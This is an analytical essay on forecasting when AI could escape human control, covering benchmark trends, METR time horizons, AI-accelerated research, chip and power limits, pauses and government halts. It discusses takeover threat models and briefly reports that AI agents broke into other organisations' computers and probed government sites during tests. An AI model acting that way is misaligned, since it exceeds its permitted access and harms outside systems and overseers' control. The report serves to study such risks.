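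In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as a working figure. Events may have begun to catch up, but the grades aren't strictly comparable because the group had dropped its older predictions, including the failed one about SWE-bench Verified. The group also admits that the scenario's account of mid-2026 was "more of a miss", since China hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort.

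Projecting a date from the pace of progress so far works only if the rest of the scenario is roughly right. The scenario's rapid final stage depends on AI speeding up AI research, which is one of the measures furthest behind schedule.

One wrong input can make a careful model's forecast badly wrong. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's review of an influential earlier model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but she assumed that better algorithms would make AI training 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, annual gains of 30% multiply efficiency by about four, and gains of 200% multiply it by more than 240.

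### Dates that move both ways

Forecasters who expect to move their date earlier soon should move it now, so a long run of changes in one direction suggests they have been reacting too slowly. AI Impacts' median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved 18 years earlier since the 2022 survey. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions, later during 2025 and slightly earlier in 2026.

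*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates, and treats this agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal. The methods probably aren't very independent, though, because the people behind them follow the same news and read each other's forecasts.

Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions and gives more weight to users with good records, has two popular questions on general AI. The easier one, about "weakly general AI", requires a system to do things like pass the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and play video games. The harder one also requires it to answer questions on any subject at an expert level and assemble a Lego set. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for the easier milestone and October 2032 for the harder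 one.

Forecast dates like these can move later even without setbacks in AI development. Each year that passes without the event rules out the earliest possible dates, which makes the median later unless something else moves it earlier.

Comparing forecasts from different groups can also exaggerate how far opinion has moved. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* reports that "expert medians" fell from roughly 2060 to 2033 in six years. The first figure matches AI Impacts' survey of researchers, but the second is the same page's figure for the Metaculus community in February 2026. Researchers' forecasts have moved only to 2042.

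Metaculus has a better record than most sources, but AI seems to be one of its weaker subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions that compared Metaculus forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. The AI questions may just have been harder.

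### Why success on benchmarks says little about takeover

Benchmark scores are easier to forecast than a takeover because they come out every few months and usually follow a trend, and forecasters soon learn whether they were right. A takeover has no past cases and no trend to extend. Benchmark scores also measure only ability, which is one of the three conditions for a takeover.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' scores on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that participants' beliefs hardly converged during the tournament, despite debate.

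Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter.

Forecasts about AI systems' goals are especially hard to grade. One reader of the AI 2027 grades objected that nobody can score a claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong". A model that behaves well may have good goals, or it may not yet have had a reason to behave badly.

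A few years without a catastrophe would do little to show which forecasts are right. In September, Paul Christiano estimated a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within a year and 15% within three. Suppose Omar trusts that estimate and a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% a year equally. If a year passes without a catastrophe, his trust in the sceptic should rise only from 50% to 51%, because the sceptic had given that outcome a 99.9% chance and Christiano had given it 96%. After three years without one, it should be about 54%.

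## What could bring the date forward

AI could turn against its makers sooner than forecasters expect if it gains dangerous abilities faster, or if companies spend less time making it safe. The pace of progress depends on spending, chips, algorithms and how much of the research AI does itself. In November 2026, some forecasters moved their dates much earlier, mainly because AI was doing a growing share of the research.

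### Money, chips and better algorithms

A company can build a more capable model by training it with more computing power or with more efficient algorithms, which need less computing power for the same result. Effective compute combines the two in one number. METR defines its growth as the factor by which the makers of an older model would have had to increase their computing power to match a newer one, using only the algorithms of their time. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute grew fourfold.

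Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected estimates of how fast the inputs to AI progress are growing:

| Input | Growth each year |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train notable models | 4 to 5 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 3 times (estimates run from 1.5 to 10) |
| Total stock of AI chips | about 3.3 times |
| Staff at the leading companies | 2 to 3 times |
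| Revenue of AI companies | about 3 times |

Multiplying the growth in training compute by the growth in efficiency gives 12 to 15 times a year for effective compute. The true figure could be quite different, mainly because outsiders don't know how fast the companies' algorithms are improving. Estimates of that improvement for the largest models range from 2.5 to 10 times a year, which would put the growth of effective compute anywhere from 10 to 50 times a year. The estimates differ partly because the low one covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, while the high one covers all of training.

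Over three years, effective compute would grow a thousandfold at the low rate and 125,000-fold at the high one. Better data may be coming. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how its pretraining had improved and called on other companies to do the same.

Spending raises both parts of effective compute. More chips allow larger training runs and more experiments, and the experiments help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

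Better models bring in more money. The AI Futures Project calculates that the leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. But investors still fund most of AI companies' spending, so that spending depends on investors' confidence as well as on sales.

### From a two-day task to a month's work

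Effective compute measures what goes into a model. Many forecasters measure what a model can do using METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks take the professionals longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

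The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can do. It doesn't show how long the agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people.

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubles every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses 4 to 4.5 months.

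In May 2026, METR's measurements reached 16 hours, or about two working days. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings still needed was

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach month-long tasks about 14 months later, in mid-2027, or after about 24 months if doubling takes seven. Raising the required success rate to 80% delays the date a lot, because the longest horizon at that rate was only 3.1 hours, almost six doublings short of a month-long task.

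| Doubling time | A month's work at 50% success | A month's work at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 12 months (May 2027) | 20 months (January 2028) |
| 4 months | 14 months (mid-2027) | 23 months (April 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (May 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |

The starting point is uncertain, though. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), so the extrapolation begins roughly where the evidence ends. METR has seen no sign of the trend slowing, but these tasks can't show whether it will continue up to a month of work.

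A 50% success rate is also too low for an AI system to do important work unsupervised. METR found that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, had uneven results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Reliability matters less to how dangerous an AI system is if the system can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed, but more if a single mistake would expose it.

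Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have answers that a program can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could do with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied. Four months is short, but these tasks are closer than METR's to the work AI would have to take over to speed up its own development.

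### When AI does the research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. AI systems now do much of the everyday work at the companies that build them. *Is This the Singularity?* notes Anthropic's report that its own models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues list other company figures:

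- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive.
- Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models.
- The share of OpenAI's research computing power that went to running AI coding systems grew 100-fold in six months.

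All of these figures come from the companies, and most measure activity. An eightfold increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in discoveries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the broader point that AI can take a growing part in research without starting a sustained process of self-improvement, which also requires each round of improvements to help produce the next.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much they would have to help. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in staff or computing power. Their condition is

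r × e × c > 1

Here *r* is the percentage by which algorithms improve for each 1% of extra research effort, *e* is how strongly research effort rises with AI's capability, and *c* is how strongly capability rises as algorithms improve.

They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. For *c*, they estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to a model's ECI score. For each improvement to lead to another of the same size, each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. A 1% improvement would then raise research effort by 0.065 × 15%, or roughly 1%, which is enough to produce the next 1% improvement.

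They then estimated how much each point had added to researchers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. To meet the condition, researchers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

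At 9% per point, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to another 0.6%, then about 0.35%, and so on. This loop speeds up progress, but each gain is smaller than the last, so the effect fades unless companies keep adding people and chips.

This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If AI only doubled productivity, each point added about 4%. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. They also think each point now adds more than it used to, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

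Even then, the acceleration might be brief. If training has two steps that cost the same and AI makes one ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45%. It can't fall by more than half until the other step also gets cheaper.

The gains might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to come first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, while the wider economy changes much less. That would be only slightly reassuring, because breaking into computer systems is largely a software skill.

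### What METR found at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. But four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at the company concluded, in a report published on 5 November, that it was developing AI very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

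Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR wouldn't be surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

The METR report is newer than Anthropic's finding and comes from outside the company, so it probably deserves more weight. But outsiders can't check it properly, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. METR also measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, which may exaggerate progress on messier work. Mother Jones quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research.

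The pace could double even if the loop doesn't sustain itself. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, a loop at 9% per point is well below the self-sustaining threshold, but it would still eventually multiply the effect of any outside improvement by about 2.4. Their estimate is therefore compatible with METR's finding.

It would also fall short of the acceleration that METR asked forecasters about in 2025, in which effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Eight experts gave a median chance of 20% that this would happen before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%.

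The two groups disagreed more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including huge swings in the world's energy use and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for each event, while the experts' was above 18%. A gap remained when METR asked them to assume that AI progress had tripled in speed. With only 18 participants, the survey is weak evidence of expert opinion in general.

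### Why the AI Futures Project moved its dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts three times in 2026. It forecasts several milestones, three of which matter here:

- An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
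- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the group's forecasters, now give much earlier median dates than they did at the start of the year:

| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
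| Before METR's November report | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change came mostly from METR's time horizons, which had been doubling faster than AI Futures Project assumed. The group also reports that Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for an automated coder from an 80% time horizon of three years of human work to one year, because he was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

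In August the group added two other methods, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. One extrapolates revenue, and the other, which the group prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo estimates that programmers work twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

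The result depends a lot on the starting speedup. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought these figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 delays the date by another year, to about May 2029.

Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that all three methods gave similar dates. But he chose the inputs for all of them himself, and the group admits that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

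METR's report then had a much larger effect than the new methods had. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so the group would give later dates if it allowed for new laws or an industry pause. The forecasts also depend heavily on one report whose main evidence is secret. If Anthropic's pace has increased by a factor of only 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2.

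Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecast dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and he thinks many of these changes to forecasts should have come months earlier because the companies had already been describing their faster pace. He adds that small differences in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can shift forecast dates dramatically.

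None of the three milestones is a takeover, though Lifland fears that one could follow quickly. Mowshowitz quotes him as "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. Lifland gives no probability for this.

### How competition shortens the time for safety

Competition can bring the date forward even if it doesn't make any model more capable. A company that fears losing its lead may cut testing short, or connect a model to important systems before the safeguards are ready. The model then has an opportunity to turn against its makers earlier, when people are less prepared to stop it.

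Suppose Priya expects that in January 2029 a company will build a model capable of escaping human control. She thinks 18 months of safety work before anyone uses it would reduce the chance of losing control to 10%, while three months would reduce it only to 20%. If a rival pushes the company onto the shorter schedule, the danger from the same model begins in April 2029 instead of July 2030 and is twice as large.

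Kokotajlo thinks fear of rivals drives the AI race more than profit does. In Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, he says that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk each worry that whichever rival reaches AGI first could become a dictator. He is describing other people's motives, and he left OpenAI in 2024 after concluding that it cared too much about profit and power. But ordinary commercial pressure could also lead companies to cut testing short.

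Faster research would make this pressure worse. Cunningham and colleagues warn that during a rapid acceleration, small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power. A company that believes a three-month lead could become permanent has a strong reason to skip three months of tests. If the pace of progress doubles, a six-month delay also sets a company back as far as a one-year delay did before.

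Competition between countries could also bring the date forward. In August, the AI Futures Project cited an analysis that put China's best models about seven months behind the leading American ones. A US government determined to stay ahead might therefore refuse any safety delay longer than that, unless China agreed to slow down too. The group saw no sign that China had made getting more computing power a national priority, so this race may be less intense than some American companies assume.

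Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote two endings for their scenario *AI 2027*, a "race" and a "slowdown", which start from roughly the same premises. They meant the slowdown to be the more hopeful one. The endings are fiction and can't show how likely either outcome is, but they illustrate how much could depend on what people do after AI becomes capable enough to be dangerous.

Competition already limits what outsiders can check. According to Mother Jones, McCandlish said Anthropic redacted METR's evidence partly because it could have helped competitors speed up their research. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to its employees', but that access still depends on company policy. If the companies start to see more of their safety evidence as a trade secret, outsiders may learn about a dangerous model too late to act.

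## What could push the date back

The forecasts with the earliest dates assume that money, chips and new ideas will keep coming, and that nobody will deliberately stop the work. Any of these assumptions could prove wrong, and the resulting delay might last weeks or decades. It would make AI less dangerous only if people used the time to make it safer.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes one of the most detailed arguments for a late date. Allyn-Feuer, an AI director at a drug company, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, define "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for about $25 an hour or less. They estimated a 0.4% chance of it by 2043 by multiplying the chances of ten conditions, which cover most of the obstacles that people still argue about.

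### Missing breakthroughs

Bigger versions of today's models may never become AGI. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 researchers thought adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to zohaibahd in *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*. This result doesn't show that they think AGI is far away, because companies are also trying new methods. Some researchers in the Cybernews poll also seem to expect the necessary breakthrough soon.

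Kinas (2026), in *Insights from the Frontier*, summarises eight interviews from January 2026 with AI company heads and others, and lists four things today's systems lack:

- continual learning, which means picking up new skills after training has ended
- planning over long periods
- world models, or an internal sense of how the physical world behaves
- robustness, which means coping with unfamiliar situations

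Planning may already be less of an obstacle than it was in January. By May, METR was measuring time horizons of 16 hours, although its tasks are tidier than most real work.

The difficulty of making AI robust has caused much longer delays. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive. When they wrote, 27 had proved too early and the other four could not yet be judged. Driverless taxis have since entered regular use in several cities, years later than most of those forecasts predicted.

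Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute the delay to the difficulty of getting practice. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, because a computer can play and score a game with very little work. A driving system needs real cars on real roads, and Waymo had been collecting that experience for 14 years. Many jobs are more like driving than chess, so they gave only a 40% chance that AI would find a way to learn faster than people do.

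Since then, AI has progressed fastest where a program can check the answer, which fits this explanation quite well. But if escaping human control takes mainly software skills, trouble with physical work could delay full automation by decades while barely delaying a takeover.

### Chips, memory and electricity

AI companies have so far increased their supply of chips partly by taking factory capacity from other products. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated in 2023 that Nvidia used about 0.5% of the world's most advanced wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. In theory, Nvidia's output could grow a hundredfold if factories made fewer chips for phones and laptops.

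That spare capacity may not last much longer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes about four years. Some of the growth comes from better chips rather than more wafers, so companies might not reach the limit until around 2028. After that, they would need many more factories.

A shortage of chips could push the date back, because chip factories take years to build and depend on a few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine costs around $200 million and fills 40 freight containers, and ASML had made only about 150 of them by late 2022. The fast memory inside AI chips could also run short, since only a few companies make it.

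A shortage of electricity could also delay AI progress. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030. That is about 35 of the roughly 500 gigawatts the country generates on average, and slightly more than California produces. A gas or coal plant takes about four years to build and a nuclear plant about ten. Solar and wind farms take about two, but a data centre can't run on them alone. Getting enough power is even harder for a company that wants to train one huge model at a single site.

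How much these shortages matter depends on how many chips AGI turns out to need, which nobody knows. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated seven possibilities as equally likely:

| Wafers AGI needs | Large power plants it needs | Chance of building enough in time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | under 1 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 98% |
| 1 million | 10 | 86% |
| 10 million | 100 | 34% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 3% |
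| 1 billion | 10,000 | under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | over 10,000 | under 1% |

The 46% figure averages very different cases. Shortages will probably cause little delay if AGI needs a million wafers or fewer, but will almost certainly push it past 2043 if it needs 100 million.

### A fall in investment

AI spending can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. A company that spent $50 billion this year and tripled its budget annually would be spending $4 trillion after four years, roughly the size of Japan's economy. Some forecasters therefore expect that either AGI will arrive by around 2030 or AI progress will slow markedly after that.

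Effective compute has been growing by a factor of 12 to 15 a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues' paper, and better algorithms account for a factor of about three. If training runs stopped getting bigger but algorithms kept improving, effective compute would double about 1.6 times a year instead of 3.7. As a rough estimate, progress that now takes two years would then take nearly five. It could take longer, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

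Investors could also lose confidence before spending reaches any such limit. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that investors and car companies spent roughly $100 billion on self-driving technology over a decade. Then the value of self-driving start-ups fell 81% in the two years to October 2022. Uber and Lyft had already given up on developing their own systems, and Argo AI, backed by Ford and Volkswagen, shut down. The slump left fewer companies working on the technology, but Waymo carried on.

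A general depression would be worse, but it is less likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of one at 10% over 20 years and assumed that a depression would have a 50% chance of delaying AGI past 2043. They pointed out that US patent applications fell by over 40% in the Great Depression and didn't regain their earlier peak until the 1960s.

One critic thought only about one financial crisis in ten would cause a serious delay, since the size of AI models and the computing power used to train them don't seem to have fallen after past crises. But those models were cheap by today's standards, so a company could train one in a bad year without asking investors for billions.

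### Government restrictions

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in Wave 9 of LEAP, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order came close to meeting the terms of the LEAP question but didn't, because Anthropic had already released both models.

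Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back an earlier Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI models already had dangerous abilities. They also cited enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act that took effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later date thought that voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

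Even a successful ban on releasing a model might not delay the danger. The company could keep training the model and using it for its own research, and a model can escape control without being released.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that people would delay AGI past 2043, arguing that governments would act once cheap AI threatened jobs and national security. Societies have held back technologies before, including nuclear power and human cloning. They also gave a 10% chance that early AGI systems would themselves slow development, perhaps by warning people against building anything more powerful.

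### How ten conditions produce 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated each chance on the assumption that the earlier conditions had already held:

| Condition, by 2043 | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
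| They build enough chip factories and power plants | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

The cost of computing lowers the overall probability most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that AGI might need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more. They thought 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve no more than a hundredfold in 15 years. AGI would therefore be affordable only if it needed far less computing than a brain.

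The last five conditions concern derailment, meaning outside events or decisions that delay AI past the date it would otherwise have reached. On their own they give

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.38

Even if the technology were certain to work, there would be only a 38% chance that nothing seriously delayed AI development before 2043. The risk of war lowers that chance as much as the risk of regulation does, mainly because an invasion of Taiwan would disrupt chip production.

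The 62% risk of derailment covers 20 years, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years should use much lower risks. If the risk were the same every year, it would be a little under 5% a year, or about 9% over two years and 22% over five. Derailment is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt a forecast for 2043 than to doubt one for 2028.

### The objection to long chains of conditions

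Multiplying ten chances almost always gives a small number, and Carlsmith's shorter calculation has the same problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and forecasters make it worse when they overlook other ways an event could happen. The statistician Nate Silver made this mistake in 2015, when he gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of clearing each of six hurdles and concluded that he had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination.

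Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their conditions are general enough to leave out few alternatives. For example, they don't assume any particular algorithm. They also say they allowed for the links between conditions, and would have put the chance of building enough factories much lower if they hadn't assumed AGI was already close. They repeated the calculation for 2100 and got 41%, so the method doesn't always produce tiny numbers.

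This is a good answer to the charge that the method is a trick, but it doesn't address a more specific criticism. The calculation includes five unlucky events that could delay AI but no lucky ones that could make up for a delay. A critic suggested adding three, such as an investment boom, each with a 5% chance of getting AGI built by 2043 when it would otherwise have been late. That raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%, or to about 3% if each chance is only 1%. The 5% is a guess, but so are the original numbers, and the result shows that a few small changes in assumptions can overturn a very small estimate.

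Events since 2023 have also made several of the technical conditions look more likely:

- The necessary algorithms seem closer, given how much longer the tasks are that AI can now finish.
- Fast learning has worked where a program can check the answers, but there is less sign of it elsewhere.
- If algorithms go on becoming three times as efficient each year, software alone could cut costs a hundredfold in a little over four years.
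- AI companies have increased their supply of chips quickly, though partly by using spare factory capacity that may not last much longer.

The case for robots has changed least. Suppose the first five chances are now 90%, 60%, 40%, 60% and 70%, which are invented figures far more generous than the originals. Multiplied together, they give about 9% before accounting for derailment and 3.4% after. The total stays low largely because the milestone is so demanding.

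The milestone is probably more demanding than loss of control requires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish AI that endangers people by doing ordinary work in bulk from a superintelligence that needs to do one exceptional thing once, such as design a deadly virus. Cost hardly matters in the second case, but they thought the contest they were writing for was about the first.

Their definition also excludes an AI system that is smarter than people but too expensive for everyday work, even though such a system might still be able to escape. Without the conditions about cost, robots and mass production, their original figures give about 9%. This figure isn't the chance of a takeover, because it doesn't account for the system's goals or whether people could stop it.

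### What a pause buys

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

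In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on nearly all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

Pauses this short barely delay the date. If time horizons double every four months, two weeks is about an eighth of a doubling. But the companies wanted time to fix particular safeguards, and two weeks may be enough for that. Stopping a model from using tools also removes its opportunity to do harm, however capable it is.

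A longer pause would delay AI by less than its own length if other work continued. Suppose the computing power available for training grows 4.5 times a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 13.5 times. After a one-year pause, companies use everything they have built up in the meantime:

| What happens during the pause | Shortfall in effective compute afterwards | Lasting delay |
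|---|---|---|
| Only large training runs stop | none | almost none |
| Large runs stop and work on algorithms goes at half speed | 1.7 times | 2.5 months |
| Large runs stop and computing power stops growing | 4.5 times | 7 months |
| Everything stops | 13.5 times | 12 months |

The table probably exaggerates the catch-up. Researchers learn from each large model how to build the next, and they can't do all of that learning at once when the pause ends. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training. Technologies seem to have rarely jumped back to their old trend after a pause.

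Even a partial catch-up could be dangerous. If companies made a year's progress in two months, they would have less time to notice problems in one model before building a stronger one. A gradual restart would reduce this danger, but every company would have to accept it.

### How governments could enforce a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction, wants governments to prepare for a much longer stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by its Technical Governance Team, proposes that governments first build an "Off Switch", the monitoring, laws and institutions they would need to stop AI development if they chose to. They might later use it for a "Halt", a worldwide ban on developing and deploying the most advanced AI until researchers could show that it was safe to continue. The team thinks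 showing this might take decades of research.

People who consider extinction unlikely could still support an Off Switch, because it would cost far less than a halt and governments could also use it against terrorists or in an emergency. The team admits that a halt would be hard to bring about, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy.

Enforcing a halt would depend mainly on tracking chips. Training an advanced model takes many thousands of them, in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors would know where to look. Better algorithms would gradually make this tracking less effective. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 410 in five years, which would be much easier to hide. A lasting halt would therefore have to limit research on algorithms too, which is far harder to inspect than a data centre.

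Countries have often cheated on arms agreements. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, but Italy misreported the weight of its ships, Britain used a loophole, and Japan eventually left. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty banning them. But the naval treaty stopped countries from building new battleship fleets for years, so an agreement that countries partly evade can still cause a real delay.

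The team also considers how countries could delay AI without an agreement, by sabotaging each other's projects or threatening to. This works only while countries can see what their rivals are building and can damage it. The team rates the risk of losing control as medium in this case, low under a halt, and high if governments mostly leave companies alone. These ratings are the team's own judgements, and it favours a halt.

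### When a delay makes AI safer

Delaying the date when AI becomes able to escape control doesn't automatically make people more likely to stop it. Suppose control would have a 20% chance of failing if that ability arrived today, and each year of good safety research lowers that chance by a tenth of its current value. After a five-year delay with such research, the chance of failure would be about 12%. If safety research also stopped for those five years, the chance would still be 20% when the ability arrived.

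The cause of a delay matters as much as its length. In a slump, companies might cut safety staff along with everyone else. A chip shortage would give researchers more time to study existing models but less computing power to do it. If AGI needs a breakthrough, some of today's safety methods may not work on whatever replaces current models. A deliberate pause is the only one of these delays that people can plan to suit the needs of safety research.

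LEAP's experts thought an AI catastrophe would be much less likely if progress were slow, partly because people would have more time to prepare. But AI is also much weaker in LEAP's slow scenario, so their estimates don't show how much safer the same AI would be if it arrived later.

The best time for a pause is also uncertain. Researchers can't test safeguards on abilities that no model has yet, so a pause might be most useful shortly before AI becomes able to escape. Waiting that long is risky, because nobody knows exactly when that point will come, and companies would have the most to lose by stopping then.

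A company that pauses alone delays only its own models. If a less careful rival then takes the lead, the first dangerous system could arrive almost as soon as it would have without the pause, and with weaker safeguards.

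## What losing Taiwan's chip factories would do to AI progress

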